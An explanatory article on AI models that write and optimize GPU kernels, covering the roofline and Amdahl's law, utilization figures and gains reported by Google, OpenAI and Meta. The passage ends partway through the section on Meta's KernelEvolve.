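# Automated kernel optimization as a feedback loop in AI development

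## What are kernels, and how can a model that writes them speed up AI development?

Kernels are small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on the chips that train and run AI models. Automated kernel optimization uses AI models to write kernels and make them faster. Faster kernels let the same chips do more work in less time. An AI company can use the saved computing power to develop its next model, and if that model writes even faster kernels, the result is a feedback loop. The first well-known case was Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a coding system that used the company's Gemini models to speed up their own training.

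Better kernels can speed up AI chips because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In the online book *How to Scale Your Model*, Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily manage only a tenth of that while it moves numbers around in memory. Much of a kernel engineer's work is reducing this waiting.

### How a chip runs a model

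Most AI models run on accelerators, which include graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips such as Google's TPUs. On these chips, a language model runs as a long series of operations on large arrays of numbers. Programmers usually describe these operations in a software library such as PyTorch, which launches one or more kernels for each operation. A kernel's work is split into many threads that run in parallel, and the chip assigns them in blocks to its processors. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has 108 of these processors. If the work is divided poorly, some of them sit idle. In an example from Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a GPU with eight processors receives twelve equal blocks. It runs eight blocks first, then the remaining four while four processors sit idle.

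The processors draw on a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the A100, whose main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The memory on the processors delivers about 19 terabytes per second but holds only 192 kilobytes per processor, roughly 20 megabytes in all. A large model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, fit only in the main memory. So a kernel loads its inputs from there, does its arithmetic on the processors and writes the result back, and the next kernel often begins by loading that result again.

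A good kernel loads data and computes at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the running time:

time ≥ max(arithmetic operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Nvidia's H100, the generation after the A100, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the same book. A computation therefore has to do about 300 arithmetic operations for every byte it moves to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

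Many operations fall far short of that. By NVIDIA's figures, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does one step of arithmetic for every four bytes. A linear layer, the matrix multiplication that makes up most of a neural network, does 315 steps per byte when it processes 512 inputs together. With a single input it does one step per byte, because the chip must load the whole weight matrix either way.

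This bound, called the roofline, is the fastest speed that a chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow for a given operation. The name comes from the shape of the graph, which slopes upward where memory sets the limit and is flat where arithmetic does. Utilization is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. When only the model's own arithmetic is counted, it is called model FLOP utilization, or MFU (a FLOP is one floating-point operation). On an H100, the linear layer with one input could run at its roofline and still use only about a third of one percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Rewriting that kernel would not help, so an engineer would have to change the task, for instance by collecting many users' requests into one batch. In practice, the usual maximum for an H100 is 80 to 85% of the advertised peak, according to Austin and colleagues.

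### Fusion, tiling and lower precision

Fusion means merging several operations into one kernel. For example, a program might double every number in an array of one billion 16-bit numbers, which fills 2 gigabytes, and then replace the negative ones with zero. If each step has its own kernel, each kernel reads 2 gigabytes from memory and writes 2 gigabytes back. That is 8 gigabytes in total, which takes an H100 about 2.4 milliseconds at full bandwidth. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies both steps while the number is on the processor, and writes the result, so it moves 4 gigabytes in about 1.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic is the same, and the speedup (the old running time divided by the new one) is 2x.

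Compilers already make many simple fusions of this kind automatically, but language models can find less obvious ones. In Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, an early test of whether language models can write kernels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet merged a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling into one kernel that ran about three times as fast as the standard PyTorch code. Other models made a different task run more than 12 times as fast. The original code built a full matrix that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal, then multiplied it by another matrix. The models instead scaled each row of the other matrix, which gives the same answer.

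Tiling reduces how often a kernel loads the same data. Each entry in the product of two matrices depends on a row of the first and a column of the second, so a naive kernel loads the same rows and columns repeatedly. A tiled kernel splits the matrices into blocks that fit in the fast memory and does all the arithmetic it can with each block before loading the next. For 16-bit numbers and square output tiles *b* entries wide, this yields about *b*/2 steps of arithmetic per byte loaded, which is half a step for single entries and 64 steps for 128 by 128 tiles. Larger tiles are better as long as they fit in the fast memory.

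FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues wrote by hand, combines tiling with fusion. Attention is the part of a transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) that relates each token, or piece of text, to the others. The ordinary method computes a table with a score for every pair of tokens, writes it to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights out and reads them in again. FlashAttention processes the table one tile at a time and keeps a running maximum and a running sum, which are enough to compute the exact weights at the end. It never stores the full table, so in training it must recompute parts of it later. When Dao and colleagues tested it on an A100 with a medium-sized version of the GPT-2 model, the recomputation increased arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running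 time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory traffic, and many chips also calculate faster with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPU v5e does so at twice the rate. But lower precision increases rounding error. The speed difference between an 8-bit kernel and a 16-bit one therefore reflects a change in what the chip computes as well as any improvement in the programming.

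### Which kernels take the time

In most measurements, matrix multiplication takes the largest share of the time. *PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) timed Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on four A100s. Matrix multiplication took 73% of the time while the model processed its prompt and 65% while it generated its answer, and attention took 8% and 18% respectively. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) measured the training of Meta's Llama 3 8B on eight AMD GPUs, where matrix multiplication took about 60% of the time in the two main phases.

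Large production systems can divide their GPU time differently. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced inference, the running of finished models, on Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. Attention took 36% of the GPU time spent on the 30 operations they selected, and the top five operations together took about 64%. These shares are not directly comparable with the single-model timings, because they exclude all other operations and average over some 20 models. In all three cases, though, a handful of kernels accounts for most of the time, and those are the ones worth improving.

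An operation's share of the arithmetic doesn't reliably predict its share of the running time. In measurements from *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026), softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into weights, made up 0.56% of GPT-2's arithmetic but 22% of its running time on an H100, with a text of 8,192 tokens and no fusion. This is partly because softmax needs exponentials, which the H100 computes about 256 times more slowly than the multiplications inside a matrix product. The newer B200 has more than twice the H100's matrix speed but no more exponential units per processor. *FlashAttention-4*, a version of the attention kernel for the B200, therefore computes some exponentials with a polynomial on units that would otherwise be idle, and it reaches 71% utilization.

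Some of the lost time occurs outside any single kernel. Chips in a group must exchange results, which took 12% of the prompt-reading time in Zhang and colleagues' test. There are also short gaps between kernels. In the training run that Kurzynski and colleagues studied, the largest loss came from power management, which kept the GPUs below their top clock speed.

### How a model optimizes a kernel

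Models that optimize kernels work in a cycle. The model proposes code, a compiler translates it for the chip, a test program times the code and checks its output against a trusted version's, and the model revises the code based on the results. *Xe-Forge* (2026) describes generating, compiling and verifying as the core pattern that current systems share. Some developers also use the cycle to train models on the outcomes of their own attempts.

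*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a very simple optimization loop. The system changes one file, tests it, and keeps the change if the kernel runs more than 1% faster; otherwise it undoes the change. Each round takes about 90 seconds, split equally among checking, timing and the model's own work, so the system can make 300 to 400 attempts in a night. It checks correctness before speed because a fast kernel with wrong output is useless. The checks include inputs of awkward sizes, numbers chosen to provoke rounding problems, and repeated runs that must agree to the last bit. KernelBench used a less strict test, in which a kernel passed if its output matched the original's within a tolerance of 0.01 on five sets of random inputs.

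More elaborate systems also show the model where a kernel spends its time. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* gives it readings from a profiler, a tool that records what each part of the chip is doing, and tries several fixes in parallel. In one published run on an H100, the task was to multiply a matrix with 2,048 rows and about a million columns by a vector. The first correct kernel took 9.52 milliseconds. The profiler readings showed that each block of threads held so many intermediate values that few blocks could run at once, which left too few memory requests in progress. Holding fewer values cut the time to 6.80 milliseconds, reusing parts of the vector cut it to 6.20, and changing the loading pattern cut it to 4.03. The system then dropped tiling and gave each row its own small program, which took 1.95 milliseconds. Little further speedup was possible, since reading the matrix once takes at least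 1.3 milliseconds on this chip. Without profiler readings, and revising one version at a time, the same model reached only 3.20 milliseconds in eight rounds.

Not every fix works. In another example from the PyTorch team, larger tiles slowed a kernel by 37%, and the system recorded the failure to avoid repeating it in later rounds.

The matrix-vector run also shows how much a speedup depends on its baseline, the code it is measured against. The final kernel is 4.9 times as fast as the system's own first attempt. It is 1.07 times as fast as the code produced by PyTorch's ordinary compiler, which uses no language model and whose code ran the same task in 2.09 milliseconds.

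### The loop

Faster kernels free computing power, and a developer can put it to three uses that may improve the next model:

```
  model writes      same chips      computing power
  faster kernels -> do more work -> becomes free
        ^                                |
        |                                +--> larger training runs --+
        |                                +--> more inference --------+
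        |                                +--> more experiments ------+
        |                                                            |
        +----------------------- better model <----------------------+
```

Larger training runs put more computation into the model itself. More inference can serve more users and also support more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computing power. Researchers run experiments to find out which ideas work.

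Kernel-writing models can also help experiments by saving engineers' time. The Stanford lab describes a researcher with a promising new form of attention whose prototype runs five times slower than the standard one because nobody has written good kernels for it. Testing it fairly might take weeks of programming. Austin and colleagues observe that promising model designs routinely fail because they run inefficiently at scale or because no one does the work to make them efficient. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. The time saved could matter even where the kernels save little computing power.

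The strength of the feedback loop depends on each of its steps. One kernel accounts for only part of a system's running time, so how much does a faster kernel speed up the whole system? What gains have companies measured on their working systems, and do models beat code by human experts or only weak baselines? Kernel work has a quick automatic score, so does success here carry over to research that lacks one? The roofline limits how much any one kernel can gain on a given chip, while new chips and model designs bring new kernels to tune. Over time, will gains shrink as kernels approach that limit, or will new kernels sustain them?

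A company may pass the savings from faster kernels on to customers instead of using them to build better models, and it is unclear how much of the fall in AI prices comes from these savings. Forecasters often track effective compute, which is physical computing power adjusted for how efficiently software and algorithms use it. If their estimates already include kernel gains, a forecast that adds those gains separately counts them twice. How much a better model improves kernels determines whether one round of gains produces another of similar size or a much smaller one.

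Automated kernel optimization also raises questions about who can run the loop and who oversees it. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, its platform of programming tools and libraries, and models that write good kernels for rival chips might weaken that position. Export controls restrict the chips a country can buy, but better kernels get more work out of those chips. Better kernels create a similar problem for safety policies and laws that set thresholds by computing power or the pace of AI research, because a developer's capacity can grow without new hardware.

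## How much extra computing power does a faster kernel give?

A faster kernel adds computing power in proportion to the share of time the system previously spent running it, so improving one kernel often adds only a few percent. For example, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Larger gains require speeding up many kernels and reducing the time lost outside them, and the chip's peak speed limits the total gain.

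### From one kernel to the whole system

The usual formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a kernel takes a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole system becomes *S* times as fast:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the new running time as a share of the old one. The rest of the system still takes 1 − *f*, while the kernel's part shrinks from *f* to *f*/*s*.

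Google's two figures imply that the kernel took about 5.3% of the training time, since a 1.23x speedup removes 18.7% of a kernel's time (1 − 1/1.23 = 0.187) and this saved 1% of the total. Removing the kernel entirely would have raised training throughput by less than 6%. "Sped up by 23%" could also mean that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, which is a 1.30x speedup. The kernel would then have taken 4.3% of the time, and removing it would have raised throughput by 4.5%. Rounding matters more than this ambiguity. If the 1% stands for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, the first reading gives a share between 2.7% and 8%.

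Some kernels take much more of the time than others. In the Alibaba traces from Yang and colleagues, attention took 36% of the time, the second-largest operation 10% and the fifth 4%. The top five operations together took 64%, the top ten took about 80%, and the other 20 took the remaining fifth. *Ave* (Mai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher concentration on AMD's MI300X GPU, where three families of kernels take up to 90% of the GPU time during inference. These families are matrix multiplication, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

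The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares. The last column is the limit if the kernels took no time at all.

| Share of running time | Extra throughput from a 1.23x speedup | From a 2x speedup | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 36% (attention, Alibaba) | 7% | 22% | 56% |
| 64% (top five operations, Alibaba) | 14% | 47% | 178% |
| 90% (three kernel families, MI300X) | 20% | 82% | 900% |

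The gains on Alibaba's systems would be smaller than this, because the shares cover only the 30 operations in the benchmark. Each further speedup of the same operation also adds less. After a 2x speedup, attention would take 22% of the new running time, down from 36%, so a second 2x speedup would add 12% more computing power, compared with 22% from the first.

Model design also affects each operation's share of the running time. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication would therefore increase throughput by about 54% for Llama 3 405B and by less than 33% for DeepSeek-V3.

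Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a program run one after another, but on a large cluster they overlap, so speeding up a kernel can save more time than its own running time suggests. The developer Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, where one normalization kernel occupied so many of each GPU's processors that the kernels for exchanging data between GPUs had to wait. Engineers switched to another existing kernel, which was faster and left enough processors free. Each training step then took 10% less time, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, only a kernel that took at least a tenth of the step could have saved that much. A faster kernel can also save nothing if it runs alongside a slow data transfer that the step has to wait for anyway.

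The same arithmetic applies to the stages of a model's development. Beam's pretraining, the first and longest pass over text, took 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning then ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs, of which 80 to 84% generated attempts at tasks while the rest trained the model. If all these GPUs worked throughout, generating attempts took more than half of the two stages' combined GPU time. A kernel that speeds up only the training steps would not reduce the time spent on generation.

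### The utilization ceiling

For a given model, chip and number format, throughput is proportional to model FLOP utilization (MFU). Better use of the same hardware therefore cannot raise throughput by more than this ratio:

maximum gain = achievable utilization ÷ present utilization

Engineers calculate MFU by dividing the number of tokens processed per second by the number the chip could process at its peak rate. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses a formula in which training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, plus some for attention. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, so training it takes about 140 billion operations per token, not counting attention. Reflection puts each GPU's peak at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, enough for about 16,000 tokens. In steady running, pretraining reached 21% of that,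 or about 3,400 tokens per second per GPU.

An older measure called hardware FLOP utilization can rise without any increase in training speed because, unlike MFU, it counts the work a chip does when it computes values a second time to save memory.

Recent utilization figures for large training runs are mostly well below half of the peak. NVIDIA (2026) estimated utilization from the activity counters of its GPUs over 54.8 million GPU-hours. General language model training averaged 17.2%, and the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40%. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained on up to 512 A100s, which averaged about 21% utilization in pretraining and reached at most 31%. Utilization fell to 14% when the model was trained on long texts, and Beam's fell to 7.7% in a similar stage. Beam's figure probably understates the useful work, because Reflection didn't count the arithmetic of attention,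 which grows with the length of the text.

At xAI, MFU was about 11%, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called that very low but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. It is unclear whether the 11% covers particular training runs or all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, including idle ones, so it may not be comparable with other MFU figures.

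Tuned benchmarks reach a somewhat higher share of a chip's peak speed than the average training run. In NVIDIA's Megatron Core tests, 256 H100s training Qwen3-235B each performed 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 32% of the chip's peak. The testers forced an even spread of tokens among the model's experts, which real training does not guarantee.

The achievable level is harder to establish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training, and 40% is the top of NVIDIA's range. An H100 can reach 80 to 85% on large matrix multiplications, but this is a looser limit because a real run also has to do other operations and exchange data. The table gives the ceiling for both levels.

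| Training run or fleet | Present utilization | Maximum gain at 40% | Maximum gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, from The Information | 11% | 3.6x | 7.3x |
| Average training in NVIDIA's measurements | 17% | 2.3x | 4.7x |
| Beam and EngGPT2 pretraining | 21% | 1.9x | 3.8x |
| Tuned Qwen3-235B benchmark | 32% | 1.2x | 2.5x |

These ceilings cover all software improvements, including better communication and scheduling, so faster kernels alone can provide only part of the gain. A developer already running at 32% can gain little more unless it exceeds 40%.

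Changing the number format changes a chip's peak rate, so utilization can fall even when training gets faster. NVIDIA's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 GPUs in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and the 8-bit version processed 22% more tokens per second. But the peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, as *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) notes for the closely related GB300, so utilization fell by about two fifths. New chips also have higher peak rates, so a new chip at low utilization can still do more work than an old chip at high utilization.

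### Why text generation uses so little of the chip

Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), the GB200 can perform 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations and move 8 trillion bytes each second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to perform 1,250 operations per byte. Generating a token takes two operations per weight, and a 4-bit weight fills half a byte, so about 310 tokens have to share each weight that the chip loads. In Qwen3-235B, each token passes through only 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, so the system would have to process about 5,000 tokens together for every expert to receive 310. Batching helps attention less, because the chip has to read separate stored data for each user's conversation.

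Published utilization figures for inference are scarce, but Reflection's serving tests allow a rough estimate. Beam produced 122 tokens per second per GPU in 16-bit format, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. That takes about 6 trillion operations per second. If the test ran on B300s, as Reflection's tests of faster decoding did, this is about 0.3% of the GPU's peak. Actual utilization was higher, since the estimate omits the work of reading prompts.

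Memory bandwidth limits generation speed here, so such a low percentage does not mean that better kernels could make generation hundreds of times faster. Reflection instead changed the task by using speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. This made Beam's generation 1.9 to 3.0 times as fast, because the checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle.

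### Time lost outside kernels

At 21% utilization, the model's arithmetic would take only 26% of a training step if it ran at 80% of the chip's peak. Other kernels and arithmetic that runs below that speed fill part of the remaining time, but the GPUs also spend some of it waiting.

Much of this waiting comes from communication. In a large mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different GPUs, so each mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to the right GPUs and collect the results. Without optimization, this exchange can take up to 60% of the training time in designs like DeepSeek-V3, according to NVIDIA's Megatron Core report. On H100s, fast links connect groups of only eight GPUs, and the engineers had to overlap the exchange with other computation. On GB200s, where 72 GPUs share fast links, the exchange was no longer the main bottleneck.

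The CPU, the ordinary processor that launches each kernel on the GPU, then became the bottleneck. Faster kernels make this problem worse because they finish sooner and leave the GPU waiting for the next launch. The engineers reduced the delay by recording long sequences of launches that the GPU could replay with little help from the CPU.

More time goes to idle pipeline stages. Developers often divide a model's layers among groups of GPUs, each of which passes its results to the next. The later groups have nothing to do at the start of a step, and the earlier ones run out of work at the end. In a simple schedule with *p* equal stages and *m* small batches per step, each GPU is idle for this share of the time:

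idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four stages and 12 batches, the idle share is 20%, within the 15 to 25% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for four stages. Faster kernels shorten the whole step but don't change the idle share.

Failures stop the work completely. Beam's pretraining run had to recover 103 times in 21.9 days. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step and another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal utilization. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the whole run, and some of the remaining time went to other uses of the cluster. Average utilization, including the slow restarts, was 18%. Multiplying 77% by 18% gives about 14% of the GPUs' peak over the full 21.9 days, compared with 21% in steady running.

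With a fifth of the training steps left, Reflection relaunched the run with better hardware checks, new alert thresholds and a different schedule for saving progress. The share of time spent on productive training rose from 73% to 92%, which is 26% more training per day. By Amdahl's law, making a kernel twice as fast would give the same gain only if that kernel had taken about 41% of the running time.

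GPUs can also sit idle between jobs, or run jobs that do nothing. The research institute Ai2 has thousands of GPUs but receives requests for two to three times as many as it can supply. Even so, some of its researchers used to run empty programs to reserve GPUs, so that they could start debugging without waiting, according to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*. Ai2 responded with a new scheduler that gives research projects budgets of GPU time. Software changes can reduce most of these losses, so AI models may help too, but not by rewriting kernels.

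### What a gain is worth in time

Developers keep adding computing power, so they would reach the level that a faster kernel gives them a little later without it. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a speedup of *S* for the whole system brings that level forward by:

years gained = ln S / ln g

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4x to 6x), according to *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year, and is a better guide to how fast the total supply is growing.

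| Extra throughput | At 5x a year | At 4x to 6x a year | At 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Gemini's training) | 2.3 days | 2.0–2.6 days | 4 days |
| 11% (Beam's kernel replacement) | 24 days | 21–28 days | 42 days |
| 25% | 51 days | 45–59 days | 89 days |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 4.6–6.0 months | 9.1 months |

By this measure, Google's faster kernel was equivalent to a little over two days of growth in training compute. Raising utilization from 21% to 40% would be equivalent to about 4.8 months of that growth, or 8.4 months at the slower growth rate of chip sales, but it would take far more than one kernel.

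If training compute grows more slowly, the same gain is equivalent to more days of growth. Part of the growth has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that this trend will reach its economic limit around 2027, when runs last about nine months. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else compensates, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x, and a 25% gain would be equivalent to 64 days of growth instead of 51.

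Each efficiency gain moves the schedule forward only once. To keep effective training compute growing 6x a year instead of 5x, developers would need a new 20% efficiency gain every year, on top of the improvements they already make.

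## What gains have AI companies reported from production systems?

Google, OpenAI and Meta have reported gains from letting AI models optimize the production systems that train their models and serve their users. The smallest gain, which covered the most hardware, came from a new scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's whole fleet. The largest was at Meta, where new kernels raised the throughput of a single advertising model by more than 60%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had rewritten the company's production kernels and helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%.

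### Google's AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves a program by trial and selection. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
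2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the marked code.
4. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The database stores the program with its score, ready for later rounds.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't get stuck refining one idea. In the version Google DeepMind described in May 2025, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The system first runs new programs on small tests that take little compute, and only those that pass go on to tests that take more. A search needs thousands of model outputs, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions.

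Better models make the search work better, which the feedback loop requires. With only a single small model, AlphaEvolve found worse solutions for the same computing budget. But this comparison used a mathematical problem, finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, so it doesn't show how much a better Gemini would improve kernels.

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by writing a new rule for choosing a kernel's tile sizes, without changing the kernel's arithmetic. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and any other operations fused into the kernel. Engineers can run a search for every new shape, which interrupts research, or write a general rule by hand, which requires deep knowledge of the kernel and the chip. The AlphaEvolve team collected shapes from the kernel's actual users, then used half in the search and the other half to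 test the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

This is a fairly strong result for its size because the baseline was a rule designed by experts, the test shapes were not used in the search, and Google put the new rule into production. Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, said in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the team had improved the kernel's running time by 23%, which suggests a speedup of 1.30x rather than 1.23x. The white paper says the search replaced several months of engineering work, while Google DeepMind's announcement says weeks.

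AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement). It did this by editing the intermediate code that a compiler produces when translating a program into chip instructions. The compiler had already optimized this code heavily, and engineers don't normally edit it. AlphaEvolve also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs 15% faster. The system checked every edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

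The kernel is from a transformer that Google runs at scale on GPUs, but Google has not said whether it deployed the faster version or how much that version sped up the whole model. If attention took 36% of the running time, as in Alibaba's traces, throughput would rise by about 10%, by Amdahl's law.

### Scheduling, chips and customers

Google's scheduling gain came from a formula short enough to print. Its cluster manager, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if many of its processors are free, so that capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that scores each machine able to take a given job:

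score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. A job that needs 20% of each resource scores −2.4, while one that needs 20% of one and 80% of the other scores −5.25.

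The team developed the rule in a simulator with historical data and tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. They then deployed it across the fleet, where it recovered a measured 0.7% of computing resources on average. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year. Few other published gains cover a company's entire fleet. However, the rule accounts only for ordinary processors and memory, and Google doesn't break down the recovered capacity, so it is unclear how much of the gain helps AI.

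The evidence for chip design is weaker. In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, and the company included the change in an upcoming chip. Google's ordinary design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage, so the chip would probably have had it anyway. In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for TPU design. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said the next generation of TPUs includes a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit from AlphaEvolve. Google gave no figure for the circuit's effect on speed or power.

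The same update has figures for storage:

- In Spanner, Google's database, the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request fell by 20%.
- Ideas for new compiler optimizations cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, a task that had taken people months. Google did not update the 1% figure for Gemini's training.

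Some of Google's customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, sped up the training and running of models that predict forces between atoms about fourfold. Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Klarna's engineers credited "deep architectural rewrites", so the doubling probably came from more than faster kernels. It is also easier to double the speed of poorly tuned code, and Google's summaries leave out how well tuned these programs were at the start.

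### OpenAI's serving costs

The gains OpenAI reported are in its serving system, the software that routes, batches, caches and schedules users' requests to a running model. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, worked on nearly every part of that system through the coding agent Codex. OpenAI gives figures for only two of the improvements.

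OpenAI trained one of its models to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages that the company maintains. The company says the model autonomously rewrote and optimized production kernels, and that this and the model's other kernel work reduced end-to-end serving costs by 20%. Engineers used a tool called FpSan to help check that the new kernels were correct.

If the same output costs 80% as much, each dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much output. That is a large gain to get from kernels alone. If costs are proportional to GPU time and five operations take 64% of it, as they did in the Alibaba traces, all five would have to run 1.45 times as fast to cut costs by 20%.

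OpenAI doesn't say what baseline it used for the 20% figure. It could be kernels that its engineers had already tuned for GPT-5.6, or the first versions that worked. Improving the tuned kernels by this much would be far more impressive, because some of the improvement over the first versions would be the ordinary progress that follows any model release.

The other figure is a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of token generation, from work on speculative decoding. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model, the small model that proposes tokens. It then launched and monitored the draft model's training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable.

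If the two gains are separate and both apply to all serving costs, they multiply:

1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 1.44

OpenAI does not say that the gains are separate. The 15% also applies only to generating tokens, while part of the cost of serving comes from reading prompts. If generation made up 70% of the cost, the total would be about 1.38 instead of 1.44.

The true total could also be higher, because OpenAI gives no figures for two other improvements. One is load balancing, which spreads requests evenly across data centers, copies of the model and individual chips. GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed production traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new routing methods. OpenAI says that load balancing alone "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving. The other is configuration. The best batch size, division of the model among chips and handling of stored attention data depend on factors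 such as the length of prompts and answers. Engineers used broad rules because they couldn't systematically tune so many combinations. The model can now test settings for each type of workload.

Chip sales grow 2.5x a year, so a 1.25x gain equals about three months of growth and a 1.44x gain equals just under five months. How much of this gain goes toward developing the next model depends on how OpenAI uses the freed chips. The company says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity and that it wants to pass the improvements on to users, so much of the saved computing power may go to serving more requests.

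### Meta's kernels for advertising models

Meta runs more than 1,500 models that decide which advertisements to show. The models run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. Each kernel needs a separate version for each type of chip, and a version takes an expert two to eight weeks, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's paper on its system for automating this work.

An engineer tells KernelEvolve which operation to implement, on which chip and how fast it should be. A language model then writes candidate kernels. The system can use Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or Meta's own models for this. It arranges the candidates in a tree, where each new version branches off an earlier one, and scores each of them:

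score = running time of the compiled PyTorch version ÷ running time of the new kernel

A kernel that fails to compile or gives wrong output scores zero. The system picks promising branches to extend, and can return to an earlier version or start over. It stops when it reaches the target, uses up its budget or is no longer making progress.

Public models have had no MTIA code to learn from, so without help they write ordinary GPU code, which either fails to compile or computes the wrong thing. KernelEvolve therefore looks up manuals and example code for the chip and adds the relevant parts to the prompt.

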